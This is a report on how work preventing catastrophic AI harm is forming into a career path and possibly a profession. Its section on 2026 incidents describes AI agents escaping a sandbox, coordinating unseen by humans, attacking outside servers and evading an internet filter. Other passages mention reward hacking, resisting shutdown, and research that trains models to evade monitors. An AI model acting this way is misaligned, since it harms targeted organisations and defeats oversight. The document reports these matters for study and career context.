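# Preventing catastrophic AI harm: how a career path forms and whether it is becoming a profession

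## What counts as preventing catastrophic AI harm, and what makes an occupation a profession?

AI safety is work meant to prevent harm from artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Some of it deals with everyday failures, such as a medical image classifier that bases its diagnosis on an irrelevant hospital label. A smaller part deals with catastrophic harm, meaning mass death or a lasting loss of human control, caused by people who misuse AI or by AI systems that act against their makers' intentions. Several thousand people now work on preventing catastrophic harm or are training to do so.

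### What the work aims to prevent

Deliberate misuse is the easiest danger to picture, because the AI system works as designed and a person uses it to harm someone. In 2026 a criminal attacked online retailers using freely available AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Researchers counted at least 27 compromised organisations and more than 600,000 stolen payment card records. Misuse would be catastrophic if AI gave the same kind of help to someone who wants to release a disease or shut down a power grid.

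In an accident, a system fails and causes harm that nobody intended. In 2018, a self-driving car killed a woman it had failed to identify as a pedestrian. An accident would be catastrophic only if the failing system controlled something that a great many lives depend on.

Loss of control is different again, because the system may be working very competently towards a goal that its makers did not choose, and they cannot easily stop it. In 2026, agents belonging to OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, escaped their sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) and broke into the servers of several organisations, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. They were looking for information about a benchmark, or standard test, called ExploitGym. That incident was small and temporary, but the fear is of a loss of control that people cannot reverse.

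The similarly named Campaign to Stop Killer Robots has a different aim. It began in 2013 and seeks an international ban on weapons that select and kill targets by themselves (Belfield, 2020, *Activism by the AI Community*), and such a weapon may be doing exactly what its owner wants.

AI researchers disagree widely about how likely a catastrophe is. In 2015, Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher, compared worrying about one to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, has urged caution, arguing that it is better to anticipate human ingenuity than to underestimate it.

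Four terms recur in accounts of this work. *Alignment* is research on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. For example, researchers have found that a language model trained for long enough against an automatic scorer will learn to exploit the scorer's mistakes, so its scores rise while its answers get worse. Alignment researchers look for training methods that do not reward this. An *evaluation* is a structured test of what an AI system can do or tends to do. A tester might give a model fifty computers with known security holes and count how many it breaks into. A *frontier developer* is a company, such as OpenAI, that trains the most capable AI models. A *third-party evaluator* is an organisation outside the developer that tests its models or checks its safety claims. One example is the British government's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023.

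### Topic, field, occupation, profession

A topic exists once someone raises it, as the mathematician Norbert Wiener did with this one in 1949 when he warned that every degree of independence given to a learning machine is a degree of possible defiance. A topic becomes a research field when people work on common problems, publish for one another and correct one another's results. It becomes an occupation when people earn a living from it. An occupation becomes a profession when its members gain shared training, standards, an association and some control over who may practise, a process sociologists call professionalisation.

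High status and a salary are not enough to make an occupation a profession. The sociology website The Society Pages gives the example of elected politicians and political appointees, who hold elite jobs but generally need no particular credentials or training to get them.

Money, university programmes and a name are also not enough to make an occupation a profession. "Public interest technology" is a label for technical work done for the public good, often inside charities and advocacy groups. Five American foundations set up $18 million of grants for it in 2016, and by 2024 at least 63 American universities and colleges had joined a network for it. Yet when Knodel, Balakrishnan and Chambers (2025) interviewed leaders in the area and held a roundtable for *Shaping a Profession, Building a Community*, they found that the label was "both defined and plagued by its expansiveness" and that practitioners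 still wanted professional structures. The three work in the area themselves and say openly that they want it to become more organised, so their finding that it needs such structures should carry somewhat less weight. It is harder to attribute to their interest the result of an earlier survey they cite, in which roughly 58% of practitioners did not think of themselves as technologists.

### Four accounts of how expertise becomes organised

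In *The Professionalization of Everyone?* (1964), the American sociologist Harold Wilensky objected to scholars' use of "professionalisation" for almost any job that had acquired licences, certificates or a specialism. He studied the histories of eighteen occupations and found that the established professions had typically developed in the same order. First, people start doing the work full time. They then found a training school, which eventually becomes affiliated with a university. Teachers and early graduates form an association, local at first and then national. The association campaigns for legal protection of its members' title or work. A formal code of ethics comes last.

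Wilensky predicted that very few occupations would become full professions. One barrier is the kind of knowledge an occupation uses. If it is too general, laymen feel they already have it, and if it is too narrow, somebody can write it down as a procedure that doesn't require a trained person. The strongest claim to professional status rests on knowledge learned partly from books and partly by practising under supervision. In a short retrospective commentary in *This Week's Citation Classic*, Wilensky (1980) called this argument about knowledge his most original point and complained that readers had mostly ignored it. Another barrier is employment in large organisations. From data on 490 professors, lawyers and engineers, Wilensky concluded that bureaucracy may damage the ideal of service more than the expert's autonomy. An engineer in a large firm may keep much of the freedom to decide how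 to do the work but lose sight of whom it is for.

The forecast of limits had little effect at first. Seven years later, the sociologist Eliot Freidson was still forecasting a "professionalized" society, according to *A Re-examination of the Hypothesis of Physician Deprofessionalization* (1988). The sequence's main weakness is that it records what successful occupations did but does much less to explain why they succeeded. An occupation can copy the outward steps, such as publishing a code of ethics in its second year, and gain nothing. Wilensky was astonished at how many leaders of professional associations read the article and asked him to solve their status problem, which he declined to do.

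A sequence also follows one occupation at a time and leaves out its competitors. Abbott's *The System of Professions* (1988) starts from the competition between occupations. It divides professional work into three parts: diagnosis, which sorts a problem into a known kind; treatment, which acts on it; and inference, the reasoning that connects the two when the connection is not obvious. An occupation with a recognised claim to do all this for a given kind of problem holds *jurisdiction* over it. Occupations press their claims in the courts and legislatures, before the public and in the workplace. One occupation can win full control, several can divide the work, or one can end up serving under another, as nurses long served under doctors. They compete mainly through abstract knowledge, because an occupation that can redescribe a problem in its own terms can take it over. Abbott's fullest example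 is personal unhappiness, which Americans of the mid-nineteenth century took to a clergyman. Neurologists then redefined it as a nervous disorder, psychiatrists and psychotherapists redefined it again, and the chapter ends with the clergy's surrender.

An occupation's prospects therefore depend on its neighbours at least as much as on its own efforts. When a new kind of problem appears, several existing occupations will try to claim it by showing that it resembles what they already do. Rival claims to AI expertise already exist. Abbott's theory explains past contests better than it predicts new ones, because it gives no way to measure how much abstraction is enough or to tell in advance which claimant will win. His evidence comes from nineteenth- and twentieth-century England, France and America. He later widened the theory to account for politicians and universities pursuing their own aims.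 A medical licensing law, for instance, tends to pass when the same issue is useful to people in both medicine and politics. The book's age need not count against it, since *The system of professions*, a review written around the book's thirtieth anniversary, found the theory well suited to fields with loose and shifting boundaries.

Wilensky and Abbott both begin with people who already have work to do. Scott Frickel and Neil Gross deal with an earlier stage, at which a few researchers are trying to get others to take a subject seriously. Frickel and Gross (2005), in *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements*, treated such efforts as a kind of social movement. A scientific or intellectual movement has a programme for changing what a discipline studies or how, its practices offend against what most of the discipline expects, and it lasts for a limited time. They offered four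 propositions about when such movements arise and succeed:

- A movement is more likely to appear when people of high standing in a field are unhappy with its main direction.
- It is more likely to succeed when it can get research money, jobs, equipment and prestige.
- It does better the more places it has where members can spend sustained time with possible recruits.
- Its success depends on presenting its ideas in a way that speaks to the existing concerns of the people in the field.

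People in AI safety took an early interest in this theory. *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements* (Muehlhauser, 2014) is an interview published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that worked on the dangers of advanced AI and that Muehlhauser then ran. Frickel told him that scientists are largely mistaken to believe that the best new ideas drive science. In his view, ideas succeed when their champions build networks and alliances, and he described the theory as something like a recipe for doing so.

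The theory is untested as a guide to building a movement. Its propositions came from a varied set of successful and failed movements, not a systematic survey. Frickel granted in the same interview that case studies alone reveal little about the wider conditions that help or hurt a movement, and he wanted comparisons across disciplines and countries. The theory also barely addresses whether a movement's ideas are right, which matters a great deal when the catastrophe in question may or may not be coming. The commentary *Mechanisms and intellectual movements* (2014) is more balanced because it treats the growth of a science as a product of both reasoned thought and social influence.

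Experts can also acquire power without a discipline or a licence, because governments need their knowledge. Haas (1992), in the introduction to a special issue of *International Organization*, calls such experts an *epistemic community*. This is a network of professionals with recognised competence in a domain and an authoritative claim to the knowledge that policy in that domain requires. Members may come from different disciplines, but they share values that give them a reason to act, beliefs about what causes the problem, standards for judging evidence, and a practical project.

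Specialists gain influence when officials are uncertain. A minister deciding what to do about the ozone layer in the 1980s faced a hypothesised threat to something invisible, seven to fifteen miles up. Political instinct and raw data were not enough to guide the decision, so the minister needed specialists to interpret the process and explain what different actions would lead to. Such advice also reflects the specialists' own view of the world. If members of the network then take posts in ministries and international secretariats, their influence can outlast the uncertainty. Haas expected such groups to matter most where a problem is technical and its consequences are hard to estimate, but he held that the international distribution of power still strongly affects how far states follow expert advice. A study in the same issue, on the economic settlement after the Second World War, found that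 agreement among economists prevailed only in matters well away from political conflict.

The contributors to that issue tried to compare countries where an expert network was active with countries where it was not, which is a sensible way to avoid crediting the network with every success. Later scholars were less careful. In *Rethinking Epistemic Communities*, Cross (2013) reviewed the next twenty years of research and found that much of it consisted of articles on single cases. It also focused so narrowly on scientists that readers wrongly came to assume that only scientists could form an epistemic community.

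Belfield has applied the idea to AI. He took from Cross five conditions under which experts persuade: the issue is uncertain and prominent; the experts have access to decision-makers; the subject lends itself to respected quantitative data and fits existing institutional norms; the experts get involved early, or at a technocratic stage; and they are credible and more united than their opponents. He judged all five broadly favourable in 2020, but expected the opportunity to shrink as the subject lost its novelty and became more political, and he was unsure whether the community would stay united. His assessment is limited evidence about people working on catastrophic harm, because his "AI community" was a far larger and looser group that included engineers, students, campaigners and some technology workers in general. He also worked at a Cambridge centre for the study of existential risk,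 so he was assessing the prospects of a movement he was close to.

### Six tests of a profession

Each account identifies signs that an outsider can check. Most come from Wilensky. Abbott adds the question of who else claims the work, and Frickel and Gross add jobs and places of recruitment. Haas adds shared standards of evidence and warns that political influence is separate from professional standing, since an epistemic community can shape a treaty even when anyone can claim to be a member.

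Wilensky would have had a reservation about the six tests below, because he thought licences and certificates were less essential to a profession than autonomous expertise and an ideal of service. Those qualities are hard to observe from outside, so the tests measure them only indirectly, through a code of conduct and control over entry. Passing the tests also doesn't prove that the work does any good. Critics such as the sociologist C. Wright Mills held that professional knowledge is often mystification that serves a monopoly, and even a perfectly organised profession could fail to prevent a disaster.

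1. Full-time paid posts. People make their living mainly from this work, in jobs that employers advertise as such, and the jobs do not vanish when one grant ends.

2. A shared body of knowledge. Competent practitioners who examine the same system would use recognisably similar methods, and they agree on what sort of evidence would settle a dispute between them. The knowledge has to fall in Wilensky's middle range, beyond a layman's common sense but not reducible to a checklist.

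3. Recognised training. Employers or regulators accept completion of a particular course or apprenticeship as evidence that someone can do the job. That courses exist is not enough.

4. An association with a code of conduct. Practitioners belong to a body that speaks for the occupation as a whole, and it can discipline or expel a member who breaks its rules.

5. Legally required roles. A law or regulator obliges certain organisations to have the work done, in the way that company law obliges large firms to have their accounts audited. Demand for the work then no longer depends on the goodwill of the firm that pays for it.

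6. Control over who may practise. Some body can keep an incompetent person out. Certification, a voluntary proof of competence, does this weakly, because employers may ignore it; a licence, a legal permission without which one may not do the work, does it strongly. It matters who holds the power. Most American health practice laws hand it to the licensed profession itself, as *Professional Licensure, Organizational Behavior, and the Public Interest* explains, and this arrangement upholds the profession's standards while also sheltering its members from competitors. An occupation can pass the fifth test and fail this one: a law might oblige a frontier developer to commission an outside evaluation and leave it free to hire whomever it likes.

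## How did the field form, and how many people work in it?

Wilensky's sequence starts when people begin to do a job full time. In AI safety that happened in 2000, and by 2015 there were still only a few dozen full-time workers.

### From two small institutes to a research agenda

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI, in 2013) in 2000. He originally wanted to create superhuman AI as fast as possible. Within a few years he concluded that it would not treat people well unless someone worked out how to make it do so, and the institute took up that problem instead. Donors paid a handful of people to work on it outside the universities, largely using logic and decision theory. Most AI researchers ignored them.

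The subject gained a base in a university in 2005, when the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. The institute, which closed in 2024, also studied engineered pandemics and other threats to human survival. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) made the subject widely known. It argues that almost any goal would give a highly capable machine reasons to gather resources and to resist being switched off. For example, a machine told to make paperclips would have a reason to resist, since it couldn't make any once switched off. A few enthusiasts had discussed this argument for years, but the book brought it to people with money and influence, including Bill Gates and Elon Musk, who both recommended it.

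AI researchers were harder to win over. In January 2015 a new charity, the Future of Life Institute, brought leading researchers from universities and companies together with people who worried about catastrophe, at a conference in Puerto Rico that was closed to journalists. Thousands of people signed the open letter that followed, which called for research to make AI reliable and beneficial. Musk gave $10 million, and that summer the institute made grants to 37 research teams. Researchers could now get money to work on the subject without joining MIRI or moving to Oxford. Frickel and Gross think an intellectual movement needs research money, among other things.

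The field still lacked a set of problems that an ordinary machine-learning researcher could work on. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, described five, using an imaginary cleaning robot as the example. The robot may knock over a vase because the straight route across the room is faster, or cover up a mess because its reward depends on seeing no mess. It may try something dangerous while learning, such as putting a wet mop in an electrical socket. It may do poor work when people are too busy to check it, or behave badly in a building unlike the one it trained in. Researchers can study most of these faults in simple simulations and publish the results without taking a view on superintelligence.

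That same year, Stuart Russell opened the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley with about $5.6 million from the foundation Open Philanthropy. Students could now work on the problem while earning a doctorate at a leading computer science department.

### Donors who set out to build a field

Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) wanted to know how donors had made young fields grow. Muehlhauser, who had by then left MIRI to work there, studied the history. In *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (2017), he concluded that people had already tried most of the obvious methods, such as funding workshops, fellowships, courses, professorships and research centres, and that these methods often worked. His shorter *New Report on Early Field Growth* (2017) lists eight cases, including bioethics, American geriatrics and animal advocacy.

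Bioethics is the case he studied most closely. American doctors had long been the accepted authorities on medical ethics. In the 1960s and 1970s, new questions arose from heart transplants and from scandals such as the Tuskegee experiment, in which government researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated. Most doctors did not want to spend their time on these questions, but theologians and philosophers did, and foundations paid for places where they could work on them full time. The Kennedy Foundation funded an institute at Georgetown University in 1971, and within three years it had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students.

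In 1972 none of the 94 medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics, and by 1984 about 84% required one in medical ethics or bioethics. Doctors had written no textbooks for such a course, so students learned from the bioethicists' book. Government commissions and courts also turned to the bioethicists as the recognised experts. In Abbott's terms, bioethicists had taken over a part of medicine's jurisdiction that doctors had neglected. Muehlhauser thinks the funders did the obvious things and were lucky that so much came of them.

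Two of his other cases, cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) and molecular nanotechnology, went badly. Their advocates sought public attention before they had done much technical work, and they disparaged cryobiologists and chemists in neighboring fields. The resulting hostility plausibly stunted both fields. AI safety ran the same risk in 2014, when its best-known work was a popular book by a philosopher. *Concrete Problems* probably did a good deal to avert it, because it gave machine-learning researchers problems to work on without describing their existing work as dangerous.

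The case studies are weak evidence that money causes fields to grow. Muehlhauser read or skimmed published histories, and apart from bioethics his investigations were quick. He chose cases partly because they resembled AI-risk research in mid-2016 and partly because good sources existed, and fields that never took off are unlikely to have published histories. The claim that funding "often works" therefore comes without an estimate of how often it fails. The environmental movement also grew very large with many small donors, whereas AI safety has depended on a few big ones.

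Donors went ahead with the whole list. The Center for AI Safety's *Field Building Projects* describes workshops, competitions, fellowships and social events for researchers, and the San Francisco charity also runs a computing cluster. People in the field now call such work field-building. *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, cites a survey of several hundred people in AI safety as part of the evidence that field-building works. More than 60% named a specific field-building project as one of the most important influences on their choice of path. Coefficient Giving, which ran the survey, pays for many such projects, and 80,000 Hours counts itself among them. The survey also covered only people who joined the field, so it doesn't show how many would have joined anyway once chatbots were in the news every day.

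### Company teams and state institutes

OpenAI began work at the end of 2015. DeepMind, a London company that Google had bought in 2014, was building a safety team at about the same time. In 2021 Amodei and others left OpenAI to found Anthropic. The companies offered higher salaries and access to the largest models, which few universities could afford to train.

Research meant to make AI safer can also speed up its development, and the field has never settled this conflict. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind showed people pairs of short video clips of a simulated figure moving and asked which was better. They used about 900 answers to train the figure to do a backflip, which is hard to specify in code. The researchers meant the method as a way to give AI systems goals that people can recognise but not write down. Companies later used it to turn raw language models into usable chatbots,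 including ChatGPT. Some critics think the field has done more harm than good, partly by speeding AI up, a view that 80,000 Hours reports but does not share.

ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most eminent researchers in machine learning, signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Frickel and Gross would have expected the backing of such eminent people to matter, and it also made the subject respectable enough for governments to take up.

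Britain set up a taskforce in 2023 and turned it into the AI Safety Institute that November, the month Britain hosted an international summit at Bletchley Park. The United States announced its own institute the same week, inside the agency that sets technical standards. Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Canada followed, and a network of such bodies first met in San Francisco in November 2024. That month the British and American institutes published a joint evaluation of a new model from Anthropic. AI companies gave the institutes access to their models voluntarily.

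State institutes gave the field its first salaried posts that did not depend on a donor or on a company with a product to sell, though these posts do depend on ministers. In February 2025 the British government renamed its institute the AI Security Institute and said it would focus on threats such as weapons, cyber-attacks and crime, not bias or free speech. In June the American institute was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, complained that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. Both institutes continued to test models.

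### The agent incidents of 2026

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, the OpenAI agents that had escaped their sandbox attacked Hugging Face, which disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI established only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026) reports that the agents had worked together without alerting humans. METR, a non-profit evaluator, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

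At the end of July, Anthropic announced that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured security tests, some of them as early as April. On 20 September, an agent that OpenAI was training got past a filter on its internet access and asked an outside chatbot questions. OpenAI stopped that training run and soon afterwards paused most other work in which its most capable models use tools.

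The alarm reached the wider public between those two events. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused the two companies of gambling with people's lives. Noahpinion, an economics newsletter, called it puzzling that news of this resignation spread so widely when news of several earlier ones had not, and suggested that the Hugging Face attack or a recent AI breakthrough in mathematics might have made people more receptive. Within days Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called for the industry to slow down.

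In a September survey of 1,277 American adults, reported in The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, 73% were concerned that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. About 55% thought a slowdown would be good, and 13% thought it would be bad. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% were concerned that AI might threaten human survival, but respondents worried much more about people using AI to hurt others. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

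It is less clear that many people changed their minds in September. In the survey of 1,277 adults, the share who thought AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36% in August to 39%, which could easily be chance. Much of the worry may have predated September.

The effect on careers is also still uncertain. Marketplace's *Only in San Francisco* (2026) describes Matthew Khoriaty, who turned down a job at Amazon worth nearly $200,000 a year for an AI safety fellowship that paid a third as much. LinkedIn announced on 1 October that hiring demand for AI safety roles had risen 91% in a year, according to the South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo's *성능 경쟁 커질수록 통제도 과제* (2026). Most of that year came before the incidents. LinkedIn's category also includes people who add safeguards to commercial products, many of whom do work unrelated to catastrophic harm.

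### Counting the people

Nobody keeps a register of people who work in AI safety. The most detailed estimate is in Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (September 2025). He searched for organisations with Google and Gemini Deep Research, an AI web research tool. He then looked at each organisation's staff page, LinkedIn and publications, and made what he called an intuitive guess at its number of full-time equivalents (two half-time workers count as one). His totals were about 600 in technical research and 500 in other work, such as policy, governance and advocacy. In his earlier *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022), the totals were 300 and 100.

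Readers soon found overcounts and undercounts, which partly cancel out. Apart Research, a non-profit that runs research competitions, appeared twice in the technical list, once with 10 FTEs and once with 40. McAleese merged the entries into one of 30, and his total for active technical organisations fell from 620 to 604. A member of the Berkeley centre thought it had about 18 technical FTEs, not the 10 on the list. A researcher at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre objected that its figure of 25 was too high, because perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant.

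A more serious objection is that the method misses people who work outside AI safety organisations. A professor who works full-time on making language models safe, but in an ordinary computer science department, may not be counted. Readers also pointed out that several Chinese groups were missing. McAleese agreed that he had estimated only how many people work at AI safety organisations.

The company figures look much too low. The technical list has 40 FTEs at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 5 at Meta, a total of 90, while the British institute alone has 50. The policy list adds only 20 company staff, none of them at Anthropic. McAleese tried to count teams that work full time on safety or interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), and he conceded that he might have missed people at fast-growing companies.

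Six months later, Olson (2026) estimated in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that the AI companies had 373 safety staff, more than three times the earlier estimate. Other reports put OpenAI's safety staff at about 200 and xAI's at two or three. Olson's figure is also rough, and her column leaves unclear who counts as safety staff. Her figure may include people who stop chatbots from giving bad medical advice, whom the earlier estimate would have excluded.

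BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory courses, has reached more than 7,000 people, and nearly 1,000 of them now have full-time AI safety roles, according to 80,000 Hours. That would be almost everyone in a field of 1,100 FTEs. It is far more likely that the 1,100 estimate is too low or that BlueDot uses a looser definition of an AI safety role, and probably both are true.

### Why the growth rates disagree

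If the field grew from 400 people to 1,100 in three years, it grew by about 40% a year. The curve that McAleese fitted to his technical figures rises by only 21% a year. 80,000 Hours describes growth of "3000% over eight years", from a few dozen people in 2017 to more than a thousand in 2025, which is about 54% a year.

| What is compared | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| All FTEs, 400 in 2022 and 1,100 in 2025 | 40% |
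| Technical FTEs only, 300 and 600 | 26% |
| All other FTEs, 100 and 500 | 71% |
| McAleese's fitted curve, technical FTEs since 2010 | 21% |
| 80,000 Hours, 2017 to 2025 | 54% |

All five rates rest wholly or partly on the same 2025 list, so they are not independent. 80,000 Hours took its figures from McAleese and from a 2017 estimate by Benjamin Todd, one of its founders. Its rate depends heavily on how many people "a few dozen" means. Growth to 1,100 was 47% a year if 50 people worked in the field in 2017, and 61% if 24 did.

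The fitted curve understates growth because McAleese gave every organisation its 2025 size in every year since it was founded, which inflates the early totals. For example, he counts 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind in 2010, the year it opened. His figures imply about 50 people in the field in 2015, but a reader who was around at the time remembered 30 at most. McAleese accepted that his figure was too high.

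The 40% errs in the opposite direction, because the 2025 search was wider than the one in 2022 and so picked up some people who had been working in the field all along. The organisations on the 2025 list that already existed in 2022 add up to about 680 FTEs at their 2025 size, far more than the 400 he counted at the time. Growth from 680 to 1,100 would be only 17% a year. That is too low, since many of those organisations were smaller in 2022, but it suggests that a good part of the 40% comes from better searching. The error is worst outside technical research, where the same calculation gives nearly 300 FTEs for 2022 against an original count of 100, so the 71% growth figure is very unreliable.

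The field's growth rate seems most likely to be between 20% and 35% a year. This fits an outside figure from *AI safety undervalues founders*, a November 2025 essay with data from the MATS fellowship programme, which puts growth in the number of researchers actually deployed at 25% a year. By its own account, the essay consists largely of opinions without much support. Even 35% is slow compared with growth at the companies whose systems the field is trying to make safe. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in 2025, or nearly 80% a year.

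### Researchers outside the dedicated organisations

In a 2024 forum discussion, *What happened to the only 400 people work in AI safety*, McAleese wrote that he suspected academia was growing faster than the field's new organisations. A 2026 count of conference papers supports him. It covers all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 by ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the main machine-learning conferences. A language model used each paper's title and abstract to sort it into one of four classes: AI safety, truthfulness and reliability, ethics and fairness, or general capabilities.

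Papers classed as safety rose from 9 of 2,701 (0.3%) in 2019 to 999 of 11,979 (8.3%) in 2026, with that year's NeurIPS still to come. The steepest rise was from 101 papers in 2023 to 370 in 2024, roughly when work begun after ChatGPT's release would have been published.

The compilers then searched the first page and part of the acknowledgements of each paper for links to known safety organisations, fellowships and funders. They found links in 5 of the 9 papers from 2019, but in only 150 of the 954 papers from 2026 whose text they could retrieve. The dedicated organisations publish more every year, but most of the growth comes from elsewhere. The search will have missed some links, but it would have to have missed several hundred to change this result.

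It is harder to say whether those other authors work on preventing catastrophe. Interpretability is the largest topic, with 657 papers over the eight years, and adversarial robustness, the study of inputs designed to fool a model, has 298. Researchers pursue both for many reasons. Only 9 papers deal with control, ways to keep a system from doing damage even if it is working against its makers, and only 3 with biological risk. A model that sees only titles and abstracts will also pick up changes in fashionable wording, since an author who wrote "robust" in 2019 may write "safe" in 2026 about much the same experiment. On the other hand, the count leaves out reports, preprints and blog posts, where much of the dedicated organisations' work appears.

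### How many people work in the field now?

Nobody has published a full headcount since September 2025, so any figure for late 2026 is an extrapolation. Growth of 20% to 35% would turn 1,100 FTEs into roughly 1,300 to 1,500. The original count was probably too low, judging by how McAleese has revised his estimates for earlier years. In 2022 he thought that fewer than 50 people had worked on technical safety in 2016, but by 2025 he thought that more than 100 had. A reader calculated from such revisions that the 2025 figure might need to rise by 50% to 100%. McAleese replied that part of the change came from his new way of modelling the early years, so the true correction may be smaller. Applying the reader's full correction to the 2026 estimate gives 2,000 to 3,000 FTEs.

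Earlier estimates were just as uncertain. Hilton (2023), in *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?*, raised 80,000 Hours' estimate from 300 to 400 people and gave a range of 200 to 1,000.

That count does not include trainees. 80,000 Hours reports that Kairos and Constellation, which run programmes for newcomers, expect the field to train about 2,000 research fellows and about 300 fellows in other work in 2026. If they are right, the field will train about as many people this year as it employs.

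## What jobs are there, and what skills do they use?

Most of this year's trainees are preparing for research, but employers also want chemists, counterintelligence specialists, security engineers, recruiters and editors. Some of these jobs require no AI experience.

### Alignment and interpretability research

Alignment researchers work mainly at AI companies, universities and non-profits. *AI safety technical research*, by the charity 80,000 Hours, divides them into empirical researchers, who run experiments on today's models, and theorists, who use mathematics to work out how future models might behave. Theorists have fewer jobs to choose from.

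Segye Ilbo describes an example project from a current Anthropic job notice, in which researchers train a model to defeat a safety technique and then test how well existing defences hold up against it. The defence might be a monitor, a second model that reads the first one's work and flags anything suspicious. A researcher would write tasks that give the first model a chance to do damage, and train it to do so without being flagged. The researcher would then count how often the monitor missed the damage, look for what the missed cases had in common, and write up the results so that colleagues could build a better monitor. OpenAI has a similar post, *Researcher, Loss of Control*, in the team that prepares for the most severe threats.

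Interpretability researchers have studied how DeepMind's chess program AlphaZero learned the game. They tested copies of it from different stages of training to see whether its internal activity reflected human ideas such as king safety.

Empirical work takes a lot of programming. Google DeepMind once said that it would probably interview anyone who shared its interests and could reproduce a typical machine-learning paper in a few hundred hours. An Anthropic hiring manager's test was whether someone could, with a few weeks' work, add a complex feature to a major machine-learning library or fix a very serious bug in one. Neither test requires a background in safety. AI systems now write much of this kind of code, so passing either test is probably weaker evidence of skill than it used to be. People who lead research also need to judge which questions are worth asking, and the vast majority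 of them have a doctorate.

Researchers disagree sharply about which approaches will work. 80,000 Hours warns newcomers that some colleagues will probably think their work is useless, whichever approach they choose. This disagreement suggests the field may not meet the second test of a profession, a shared body of knowledge.

### Evaluation of dangerous capabilities

Frontier developers, state institutes and third-party evaluators such as METR employ people to test what models can do. In December 2025, OpenAI was looking for someone to run its own programme, called Preparedness. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in a post, "This will be a stressful job" (Fortune, 2025).

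According to the job notice, OpenAI's *Head of Preparedness* leads a small team and is responsible for evaluations, safeguards and threat models, which are accounts of who or what might cause a disaster and how. The head must also ensure that test results affect decisions about releasing a model. OpenAI wanted technical depth in machine learning, security or a neighbouring field, and experience of leading technical work. It listed biosecurity only as a bonus. OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro, who had already worked on AI safety at Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety*.

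### One evaluation from start to finish

According to OpenAI's job notices, several people share the work of an evaluation, such as finding out whether a new model could help somebody make a biological weapon.

A threat modeller starts by asking who might try to cause a particular kind of harm and what currently stops them. The person might have some laboratory training and be able to find instructions, but keep failing at experiments because they have no experienced colleague to ask. The team then needs to test whether the model can give the help that such a colleague would, which a quiz on biological facts wouldn't measure. OpenAI wants its *Threat Modeler, Preparedness* to have experience of analysing threats, perhaps in security or national security, and to understand how evaluations work, but it doesn't ask for a biologist.

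A biologist designs the test. OpenAI's *Biosafety Red Teaming Specialist* helps decide the questions, the scenarios and what counts as success. (Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.) The job requires at least eight years of technical experience with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear dangers. In this example, the biologist might describe 100 failed experiments with harmless organisms that cause similar difficulties, and state what a helpful answer to each must contain.

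Engineers then build the software and run the test. They give the model the questions and any tools an attacker would have. They also check that a low score reflects a lack of ability, not a refusal to answer or a fault in the software. A job board's summary of the requirements for OpenAI's *Researcher, Frontier Biological and Chemical Risks* lists machine-learning engineering, monitoring and project delivery, but not biology.

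Suppose the model solves 70 of the 100 problems. Engineers can estimate how much chance might have affected the score. The standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 100), or about 4.6 percentage points, so the model's true success rate on problems of this kind is probably between 61% and 79%. Engineers can also automate the marking if the biologist's criteria are clear enough.

Only someone who knows laboratory work can judge how much the 70 answers add to the danger. If 50 of them are in any student textbook, those 50 add little. But if the other 20 solve problems that usually take an experienced person weeks, the model may seriously help an attacker.

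The biologist reviews the results and writes a short assessment of the risk, with recommended next steps. The threat modeller helps estimate how much danger would remain with safeguards in place, and the Head of Preparedness brings the findings into the release decision. Nobody can check this judgement by giving a novice the model and seeing whether they build a weapon. People also don't learn how much remaining risk is acceptable from training in biology or engineering.

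Engineering skill is therefore not enough for deciding what to ask or what the answers mean. The division is less clear in practice, because OpenAI also makes the engineering researcher responsible for scientific validity. The biologist's judgement, learned partly in the laboratory, is the kind of knowledge Wilensky thought professions depend on.

### Preventing misuse

Companies also need weapons specialists to stop customers from misusing a model after its release. Semafor's *Anthropic hires explosives expert to prevent misuse* (2026) publicized one such vacancy in March and mentioned a similar job at OpenAI.

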